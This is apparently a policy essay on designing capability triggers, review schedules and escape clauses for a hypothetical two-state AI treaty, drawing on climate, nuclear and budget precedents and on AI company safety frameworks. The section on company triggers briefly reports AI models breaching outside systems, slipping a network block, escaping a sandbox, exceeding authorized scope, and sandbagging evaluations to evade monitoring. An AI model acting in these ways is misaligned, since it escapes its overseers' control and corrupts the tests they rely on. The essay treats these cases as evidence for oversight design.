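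| Date | Parties with new pledges | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025, the deadline | 13 or 15 | Carbon Brief, IISD |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | UN climate secretariat |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 | UN Development Programme |
| 31 August 2026 | 154 | UN climate secretariat |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | Draft text for the COP31 summit |

According to the UN Development Programme (UNDP), 53 parties submitted their national climate plans in November 2025, as the COP30 summit in Brazil approached. Having to explain themselves at the summit seems to have moved governments more than the formal deadline did. Even so, more than 50 others that had planned to submit by the summit delayed until 2026.

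The new pledges added little. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report* projected in 2024 that warming this century would reach 2.6–2.8°C if governments carried out every pledge in full, and the 2025 projection was 2.3–2.5°C. But *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of the drop to changes in method and projected that the American withdrawal from the agreement would cancel another 0.1°C. The projection rose to 2.6°C in 2026, which a co-author attributed to that withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). If governments keep their promises, emissions will fall by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, but the path with the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C needs a fall of 45%, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports.

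There is some evidence of a ratchet. According to UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), 89% of the first 64 parties to submit new pledges set targets for their whole economy, up from 81% in their previous pledges. WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026) reports that 90% of the larger group that had submitted by 2026 credited the stocktake with informing their pledges, though governments have an incentive to say so. The draft COP31 text, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), contrasts today's projected warming of 2.6°C with projections of more than 4°C from before the agreement. Cheaper solar and wind power would have closed part of that gap without any treaty, but nobody can observe how much.

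The evidence against is more direct. By September 2025 only 13 countries, with less than 1% of global emissions, had updated their targets for 2030 (Carbon Brief's *UNEP*). The gap between what governments pledge and what their policies would achieve narrowed in 2026, mainly because UNEP excluded the American pledge from its calculations (Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). The United States had filed that pledge on time, shortly before the inauguration of a president who had promised to withdraw.

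The COP31 summit in November 2026 failed to adopt its main text. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it, partly because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels (Carbon Brief's *COP31*, 2026). The summit also failed to agree on guidance for future pledges, so that item moves to the next session under the rules of procedure (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*). The next stocktake is due in 2028, but the next scientific assessment may not be ready in time (National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*).

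So the calendar has persuaded most governments to write a plan, usually late. It has done much less to make the plans stricter.

### The nuclear review conferences

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, has had reviews every five years for far longer. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Its 191 parties adopt the outcome of a review by consensus, which they last reached in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

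The next three conferences each failed over a different dispute. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 because of a dispute over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022, months after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

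In May 2026 American diplomats insisted that the text say Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and complained that the drafters had dropped a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. After four weeks the conference president decided not to put the text forward.

The text would have done little to tighten countries' commitments even if everyone had accepted it. Drafts shrank from 13 pages to eight during the negotiations. The five nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments about their own arsenals. By the final version, diplomats had dropped references to a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, a pause in making bomb material and a successor to New START, the US-Russian treaty that had recently expired (United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*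 (2026)). The remaining text mostly reaffirmed promises from 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

The conference could not agree even on changes to its own procedure. The draft would have set up structured discussions of the nuclear powers' self-reports. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process separately, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. The next review conference is in 2031.

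Three reviews in a row of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have produced no tightening, although its obligations continue whether or not a conference succeeds, and few states have acquired nuclear weapons since 1970. Reviews did lead to tightening under the Montreal Protocol, where governments could change the limits by a two-thirds vote and manufacturers had substitutes to sell. Two rivals reviewing an AI agreement would be closer to the nuclear case, because either could refuse stricter limits.

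### How far AI could move between reviews

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 15 times in a five-year cycle and grows 32,768-fold. If it doubles every seven months, METR's original estimate, it doubles about 8.6 times and grows about 380-fold. A and B's best model, now at 10 hours, would reach about 3,800 hours at the slower pace, or roughly two years of one person's work, and about 330,000 hours at the faster pace, or well over a century of work.

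Nobody knows whether either trend would hold for five years, and no existing test could measure such horizons. The figures matter for A and B because they show how early a review would have to act. Suppose reviews are the only safeguard, the horizon doubles every four months, and the cap takes three months to impose. Since a model may pass the safe level just after a review, the *R* months between reviews count as lead time in the earlier trigger formula. The reviewers must then impose the cap once the reading reaches

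160 × 2^(−(*R* + 3)/4) hours.

| Time between reviews | Growth at a four-month pace | Growth at a seven-month pace | Reading at which to impose the cap, at a four-month pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold | 57 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold | 34 hours |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold | 12 hours |
| 5 years | 32,768-fold | 380-fold | 10 seconds |

With reviews every five years, the reviewers would have had to impose the cap when models could do only ten-second tasks. Yearly reviews are barely better, because A and B already have models that can do 10-hour tasks and would have to agree on the cap at their first meeting. Event triggers share this problem, since somebody has to run the test, but running a test every few months is easier than reaching a bargain every few months.

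### What a calendar does better

A scheduled review doesn't depend on an agreed measurement. A and B will both know when the date arrives, even if they never write tasks long enough to measure a 160-hour horizon or they disagree about the results.

A state also can't prevent a scheduled review by hiding data. If A keeps its best model away from the joint testers, the event trigger may never fire, but the review meeting still takes place, and B can ask why A has reported no new model for a year.

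A scheduled review also makes the parties re-examine the agreement when no trigger has fired. This matters because the signpost may be tracking the wrong thing, and a danger that nobody foresaw has no trigger. On the Thames, a scheduled review brought a deadline forward.

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) give another reason for meeting before there is proof. Like Collingridge, they warn that a measure may no longer work by the time the evidence is complete, as with closing borders in an epidemic. A review lets governments act on a suspicion that would never satisfy a trigger, but it also lets them do nothing, as the nuclear conferences show.

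### Who already reviews AI

Three review bodies could inform such meetings. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and some 30 governments nominate experts to advise it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two shorter updates appeared in October and November 2025, because a yearly report could not keep up with the field. The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so a government may ignore it without breaking any promise.

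The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members write a yearly summary for a UN meeting on AI governance. Under their mandate, the summary must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. In September 2026 the panel also released a brief on AI safety and the risks of losing human control. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and backed the 22 leaders' idea of an institution that could call states together when capability thresholds are crossed. Such an institution could convene states in response to a scientific finding, whereas no one is currently obliged to meet when the panel publishes a brief.

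The European Commission has the most power to act on what it finds. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires it to consider every year whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changing, and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission can amend the high-risk list itself, subject to objections, but a new ban needs new legislation. The Act also contains an event trigger, the *qualified alert*, which a panel of independent experts can send if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to.

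Kolt and colleagues examined how four AI frameworks from the United States, China and the EU can be changed, and found that none specifies what information should prompt a change. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to foresee every contingency tend to fail. That is a fair defence within one legal system, but in an agreement between states A and B, an open-ended standard leaves each state free to decide that the information is insufficient to justify a change.

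### Combining dates, triggers and an end date

A hybrid agreement combines meetings on fixed dates, extraordinary sessions when a trigger fires, and some obligations that expire unless renewed. Each part has been used elsewhere.

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments normally review one another's nuclear power plants every three years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, they met early, at an extraordinary meeting in August 2012, but the accident did not commit them to do anything there. Switzerland later proposed a binding rule on the design of new plants, but in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration with no legal force.

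An expiry date can give parties bargaining power, but it can also end an agreement before a replacement is ready. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which its parties had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 the nuclear powers wanted to make it permanent, and to get that they accepted a stronger review process, a goal of finishing the nuclear test ban treaty by 1996 and a resolution on the Middle East. Diplomats completed the test ban on time. Once the NPT was permanent, the other states could no longer bargain over its extension. New START, by contrast, expired in February 2026 with no successor ready, and the legal limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals lapsed.

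A and B should choose the hybrid, with the trigger still doing the main work:

1. *Triggers.* Each step begins on a reading or a proven intrusion, as already agreed. No meeting can delay or suspend it.
2. *Regular sessions.* The two states meet every six months, when the joint team reports how far the cap should fall. They replace worn-out test tasks and discuss dangers that the test doesn't cover. They can tighten any step early if both agree.
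3. *Extraordinary sessions.* A reading at or above a trigger, or a notice of intrusion, brings the two states together within seven days. They settle how to carry out the step while the panel checks the evidence.
4. *Missing readings.* If a state has not let the joint team test its best model by a regular session, the next step binds that state alone until it does.
5. *End date.* The cap lapses after 24 months unless at least three of the panel's five experts renew it, for six months at a time. Reporting and joint testing do not expire.

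A six-month review cycle is a compromise between safety and officials' workload. By the table above, if the triggers failed, reviews on that cycle would have to impose the cap at 34 hours, the same reading at which joint testing begins. From then on, inspectors see every new model, and officials can consider at each session whether to start the cap early. Quarterly sessions would be safer, but officials would have to start preparing for each one as soon as the last had ended.

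The fourth rule caps only the state that blocks the test. If it capped both states and B were behind, B could refuse a test to stop A.

The end date makes ratification easier, for the reason Koremenos gives, but if both states had to agree to each renewal, the state in the lead could end the cap by waiting 24 months and refusing to renew it. The panel therefore decides on renewal, so neither state can end or prolong the cap alone. The state in the lead also cannot block a renewal by withdrawing its two experts, because the chair and the other two are enough to approve it. The experts should renew the cap unless they are at least 90% sure that the safeguards work, which is the standard set earlier for lifting it.

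The treaty also has to end the 88-hour trigger when the cap lapses, or the next test would reimpose the cap. A and B would need to agree on a higher trigger at a regular session. If they couldn't, they would still have joint testing but no cap that a test result could trigger.

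## What happened when AI companies set triggers for themselves

No two states have tried an agreement like A and B's, but several AI companies have promised to act when their models reach stated levels of capability. The companies' behavior as their models approached those levels is the closest test so far of capability triggers for AI.

AI companies publish if-then promises in documents called *safety frameworks*. If a model can do X, the company will have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay the model if Y is not ready. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted it that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out AI Safety Levels modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models were about to reach a level whose safeguards it could not yet provide.

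Holden Karnofsky, a long-time funder of work on AI risk, gave this type of commitment its name in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. In one of his examples, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to keep consumers from getting that help from it. Like A and B, he hoped that people who disagree about when such a model will arrive could still agree on what to do if it does. At a summit in Seoul the same year, 16 companies told governments that they would publish such thresholds.

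### Laws that refer to the frameworks

Lawmakers have since written the frameworks into law, but mostly let the companies set the thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, under which they define their own risk tiers.

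OpenAI meets the Californian and European rules with a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage, while the company's voluntary framework covers only harms to thousands of people or losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. Both describe the top tier for cyberattacks in almost the same words, but OpenAI promises to halt development at that tier only in the voluntary framework. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it may approve further development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI publishes any material change to this document, with its reasons, within 30 days.

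A lawsuit may give the voluntary promises some legal force. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the company's safety promises deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up related profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the court agrees with the attorney general, companies will have a reason either to keep their published promises or to promise less.

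### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

OpenAI described its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), as a "living document." The current version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, and sets two capability levels for each.

For cyberattacks, a model is *High* if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is *Critical* if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

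OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached a level. Reaching a preset score on an automated test suggests that it has, but an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before.

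By 1 September OpenAI was sure, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In tests by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI weighed these results together rather than relying on any single score.

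OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. At first it limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, and it warned that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In November it gave vetted customers a second model rated Critical, built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

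| Under the 2025 framework | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Expects to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model" | Announced a revision on 18 August, and designated Astra Critical on 1 September without mentioning a finished one |
| Must "halt further development" until it has specified a Critical standard for safeguards and security | On 7 August, paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new controls and let the rest continue |
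| Must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development | Added stricter isolation and monitored all of Astra's work with tools |
| Must have such safeguards before release | Concluded on 1 September that it had them |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on the word "specified". The company can end a halt just by writing down what a Critical standard is. On a generous reading, the controls it announced on 7 August were that standard, and nobody had yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. On a strict reading, controls on some of the work are not a Critical standard, and OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra once it thought the model might have reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI has treated models as High when it could not rule out that they had reached that threshold, and it could have done the same for Astra at the Critical level.

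The company had also left itself little time. Its April 2025 framework described the safeguards for High but deferred those for Critical. It still had not published a standard for Critical safeguards almost 16 months later, when Astra's test results came in.

The written level did have some effect. OpenAI announced an unwelcome finding within a day, tightened its controls and delayed parts of Astra's development. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber help, against 59% for the previous model. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI noted that its evidence comes largely from tests of this kind, and that Astra was less likely than the previous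 model to violate safety restrictions overall. Even so, the finding reduces confidence in both the tests that measure a model's level and the monitoring that is supposed to make a Critical model safe.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

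Two developers that both followed this rule could not lead each other to lower their safeguards, because neither could be the first to go below the other's level. A third developer without such a rule could lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

In May 2025, Anthropic provided one of the clearest successes of if-then commitments. It could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied the safeguards of the next Safety Level as a precaution. About a week earlier, though, it had narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the model's weights.

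Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company promised instead to publish roadmaps of its planned safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

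Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused alone, others would keep developing the technology. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to study the most capable models. Anthropic also argued that a company acting alone cannot provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against theft by a hostile state.

Critics took the change as proof that a company will keep a promise only until doing so hurts its business. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its account *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm.

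Both sides have a point. Suppose two companies are about equally advanced, and each would prefer to pause if the other did. Under the old pledge, a company had to stop when its model became dangerous and its safeguards were not ready. Under the new policy, it has to stop only if it is also well ahead of its competitors. Neither company is, so both continue. A promise that binds both at once solves this problem, and A and B's cap is meant to be such a promise.

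### What stopped work in 2026

Within months of Anthropic's change, both companies paused work anyway. OpenAI explained its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its later ones in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Many of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.

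| What the company held back | How long | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet with tools | A limited version returned fairly quickly | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The break-in and the finding on Astra |
| OpenAI: internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls | Much of it remained on hold on 18 August | The finding that Astra might be Critical |
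| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The break-in and the finding on Astra |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Breaches of outside systems by its own models during tests |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training got round a network block on 20 September |
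| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold in mid-November | Internal safety tests |
| Anthropic: the first stage of training for new frontier models | Six weeks | No incident, according to the company |

Only the partial pause of 7 August was triggered solely by a written capability level. Two others had mixed causes, and OpenAI's accounts of the two-week pause differ. On 18 August the company named both the break-in and the finding on Astra as causes, but on 1 September it linked the pause to the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also told reporters its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the incident. OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical only 18 days after learning that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so nobody can say how much it would have paused over Astra alone.

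Most of the other actions were judgement calls that companies made after an incident. OpenAI had to act quickly, and did, after a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet on 20 September. But a company that waits for an incident acts too late to prevent it. Signs of trouble had appeared inside OpenAI nearly two months before the Hugging Face break-in without leading to a pause.

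Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. No known harm to outsiders forced the decision, so it is the best evidence that a company can hold back a product because of a test result. The test measured how the model behaved, whereas the Critical level describes what a model can do. A and B's time-horizon test could not have caught this problem, because a model can be unreliable at any time horizon.

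Anthropic has not explained its six-week delay, except to say that it made the decision independently of any safety incident. The delay may have followed some internal standard.

The 2026 pauses show that companies will sometimes stop without a binding promise. But each company chose when to resume, and the longest pause of known length lasted six weeks. A and B's cap would last 24 months, and no company has tried a pause close to that long.

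### What A and B can learn from this

Vague thresholds are a problem for companies as well as states. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, a critic called the High standard for safeguards "super vague" because nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough. Even a numerical threshold can come too late. One sign of the framework's Critical level for AI self-improvement is that, for several months, each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks. After three months at that pace, about three new generations would already exist.

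A single company can tolerate vague wording because one group decides what it means. OpenAI's leaders applied "many hardened real-world critical systems" to Astra without having to persuade anyone. If A and B had written that phrase into their treaty, A would ask how many systems count as "many". The time-horizon trigger avoids that argument, but A and B's standard for lifting the cap does not. Their panel must be 90% sure that "the safeguards work", and nobody has written down which safeguards or what evidence would show that they work.

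The two states should write that standard before they need it. They start preparing the cap at a reading of 20 hours, and if the time horizon doubles every four months, it reaches the 88-hour trigger about eight and a half months later. If they haven't agreed on the standard by then, they should use the strictest draft that either state has proposed, so that delay does not favour the state that wants a lax standard.

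Triggers also need protection against rewriting. Anthropic narrowed a security standard about a week before applying it, and OpenAI started revising its framework when a model neared the top level. Both had some good reasons, since people learn more about a danger as it approaches. But a company is also most tempted to soften a promise when keeping it is about to become a burden. A and B could agree that once any reading passes 44 hours, half the trigger level, officials can tighten the steps, but loosening them requires a new ratification in both parliaments.

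Self-assessment is another shared weakness, and companies have begun to let in outside assessors. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. A and B's joint testers would have a stronger position than these assessors because a company could not choose them or end their work.

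The companies now say they need common rules. OpenAI has proposed shared capability limits. Each developer would show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a limit. OpenAI cited its own pause as an example of a costly choice it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their scores and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

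The comparison between companies and states is weakest on enforcement. OpenAI or Anthropic can replace a framework overnight, and no other company has a right to object. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for documented arguments about safety before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but that text alone gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a run that lacks one. Under a treaty, if one state ignored a trigger, the other could object immediately and stop honouring its own commitments. The companies' broken and rewritten promises are therefore weak evidence of whether states would keep a mutual promise, though they are good evidence of how states would be tempted to word one.

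Companies can also act faster than states. OpenAI reports that it can now stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. A and B need 14 days to declare that the cap applies and another three months to put it into effect. Each could require its companies to install such a control while inspectors are preparing the cap. This would shorten the three months and allow a higher trigger.

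## Preparing for governments that want to back out

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A's government may likewise want to drop the cap on the day it is due to take effect, even though its parliament will have ratified the cap and the panel will have upheld the reading.

### Why a sensible promise becomes unattractive

Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one when a government adopts it but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, but once people have built, it will put up dams and levees to protect them. People know this, so they build unless a law forbids it.

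Suppose that households would gain 1 million from living on a floodplain, that floods would cost them 5 million, and that a levee costs 3 million. If they believed the government would never build the levee, they wouldn't move in and nobody would lose anything. But once the houses are there, it is right to spend 3 million to prevent a loss of 5 million. Households expect this, so they move in, the government builds the levee, and the country is 2 million worse off than if the floodplain had stayed empty. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government in such cases isn't shortsighted. It makes the best choice each time, but nothing makes it consider how people's expectation of that choice affected what they did earlier.

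A's companies are in the same position as the households. If they expect the government to waive the cap, they will borrow money and build data centres for much larger training runs, which will make a waiver more likely. When the cap is due, the government will hear from lenders and employees who know what they stand to lose, while the people the cap protects don't know that it protects them.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy is a fixed rule. Within a country, a court or a constitution can sometimes hold a government to such a rule. Nobody can hold A and B to theirs, so their agreement has to survive occasions when one of them is determined not to comply.

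### A way out at a price

An *escape clause* lets a party suspend an obligation under stated conditions without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argued that such a clause can hold an agreement together, provided that a party must give something up to use it. They were writing about tariffs, where a government promises to keep rates low, then imports surge and a threatened industry demands protection.

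In their model, two governments face unpredictable political pressure in every period. Let *g* be what a government would gain by exceeding the limit now, *k* the price of using the escape clause, and *K* the most it would pay to keep the agreement alive. It then has three choices:

- If *g* is smaller than *k*, it keeps to the limit.
- If *g* is at least *k*, and *k* is no more than *K*, it pays, exceeds the limit for one period and then returns.
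- If *g* and *k* are both larger than *K*, it abandons the agreement for good.

To see how the price matters, suppose that A would gain 1 from exceeding the cap in 80% of half-years, 6 in 15% of them and 20 in the remaining 5%. Suppose also that keeping the agreement is worth 10 to A. (In the full model that value depends on the price too.)

| Price of escape | Ordinary half-year (gain 1) | Strong pressure (gain 6) | Extreme pressure (gain 20) |
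|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| 4 | Keeps to the cap | Escapes | Escapes |
| 8 | Keeps to the cap | Keeps to the cap | Escapes |
| 15 | Keeps to the cap | Keeps to the cap | Leaves for good |

At a price of 0.5, the cap never holds. At 8, it holds in 95% of half-years and A never leaves. At 15, A complies just as often until it comes under extreme pressure, when it leaves and the agreement ends. If B independently faces the same odds at that price, the chance that at least one of them leaves during the cap's 24 months is 34%. An agreement with no escape clause works like one whose price is too high for a government to use the clause.

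A government that wants to be trusted again pays openly, and the other governments punish it only if it doesn't. Nobody has to collect the payment, so the international body only has to confirm that it was made.

Trade disputes fit the model fairly well. Under the postwar trade rules, a government that used the formal escape clause had to compensate the exporting countries or accept retaliation. It could impose duties on "dumped" (unfairly cheap) imports without doing either. Governments used the escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, and the anti-dumping rules more than 2,000 times between 1970 and about 2000. When they rewrote the rules in the 1990s, they removed the right to retaliate during the first three years of each use of the escape clause, partly to make the clause more attractive. Europe's system of linked exchange rates, by contrast, became less tolerant of adjustments,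 which may have contributed to Britain and Italy leaving it in 1992. These examples were chosen to fit the theory, and Rosendorff and Milner left systematic tests to others.

They also point out that most arms control treaties lack escape clauses. They attribute this to leaders facing fewer surprises at home, because the public and interest groups are less involved in arms control and the military often helps negotiate the treaties. AI is closer to trade in this respect, because private companies with investors and customers build the models.

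But another possible reason does apply to AI. A government can remove a temporary tariff, whereas a state that trains a forbidden model during a temporary escape still has the model afterwards. An escape clause for A and B therefore has to limit what a state can gain from a single use.

### Budget rules that governments set for themselves

Governments have often tied automatic cuts to a numerical target and later had to face those cuts. The best-known example is the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which the US Congress passed in December 1985 to eliminate the federal deficit by 1991. If the projected deficit exceeded the year's target by more than a set margin, usually $10 billion, the president had to order across-the-board cuts, known as a *sequester*. Half would come from defence and half from other programmes.

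In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the US Supreme Court struck down the automatic spending cuts because Congress could remove the official who determined them, the Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office. The majority reasoned that this power would in effect let Congress control how the law was carried out. The drafters had foreseen a challenge and included a fallback under which Congress would vote on the cuts. The fallback kept the law in force, but the cuts were no longer automatic.

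In 1987 Congress gave the task to the president's budget director. It also changed the targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) shows.

| Fiscal year | Deficit target set in 1985 | Deficit target set in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion |
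| 1991 | 0 | $64 billion |
| 1993 | None | 0 |

The law already had an escape clause that let Congress suspend the targets in a recession, but Congress didn't need it because passing a new law with looser targets was easier. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the new target for 1989 was loose enough for Congress to avoid a sequester with very little deficit reduction.

Automatic cuts were triggered three times under these deficit targets. *Budget Sequesters* (Keith 2004) found that the government kept all $11.7 billion of the 1986 cuts. A budget deal replaced the $20 billion of cuts for 1988 after two months, and a later law reduced the 1990 cuts from $16.1 billion to $4.55 billion. Deficits in those three years exceeded the targets by an average of about $60 billion.

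The act did produce one large budget agreement. In October 1990 the budget office projected a deficit of $147 billion against the target of $64 billion, which would have required cuts of about 35% to the affected defence programmes and 32% to the others. Faced with these cuts, the president and Congress agreed on a five-year plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion. Senator Phil Gramm later said that forcing a compromise had always been the purpose of the threat. The agreement also replaced the deficit targets with limits on new spending and tax laws. Congress controls those laws, but a recession can increase the deficit whatever Congress does.

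A June 2026 ruling by the US Supreme Court complicates the advice for A. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator, at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar agencies have probably lost their protection from dismissal too, though the court upheld it for the Federal Reserve's governors. If A's constitution worked this way, A could not stop a president who wanted to avoid the cap from dismissing the official who orders it. The independent judgement would have to come from the panel, and A's law should let the official decide only the wording of the order. A president could still block the order, but B would know on the same day that A had broken its promise.

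Congress found it even easier to avoid cuts to doctors' fees under American Medicare, which is unrelated to the Australian scheme of that name. A 1997 formula required the government to cut fees whenever spending on doctors passed a target. The government did so once, by 4.8% in 2002. From 2003 to April 2014 Congress passed 17 laws to override the formula, some for as little as a month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015).

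Each delay made the next cut harder to accept. From late 2006, Congress wrote into its overrides that the following year's fees should be calculated as if the override had never happened. The postponed cut therefore grew, and by January 2012 doctors faced a 27.4% reduction. Permanent repeal had a high estimated cost, while another short delay always cost a small fraction as much. Brookings' *Three Cheers for Logrolling* credits slower growth in health spending with making repeal affordable, at an estimated $136 billion over ten years. The president signed the repeal on 16 April 2015 (Hahn and Blom 2015, *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015*).

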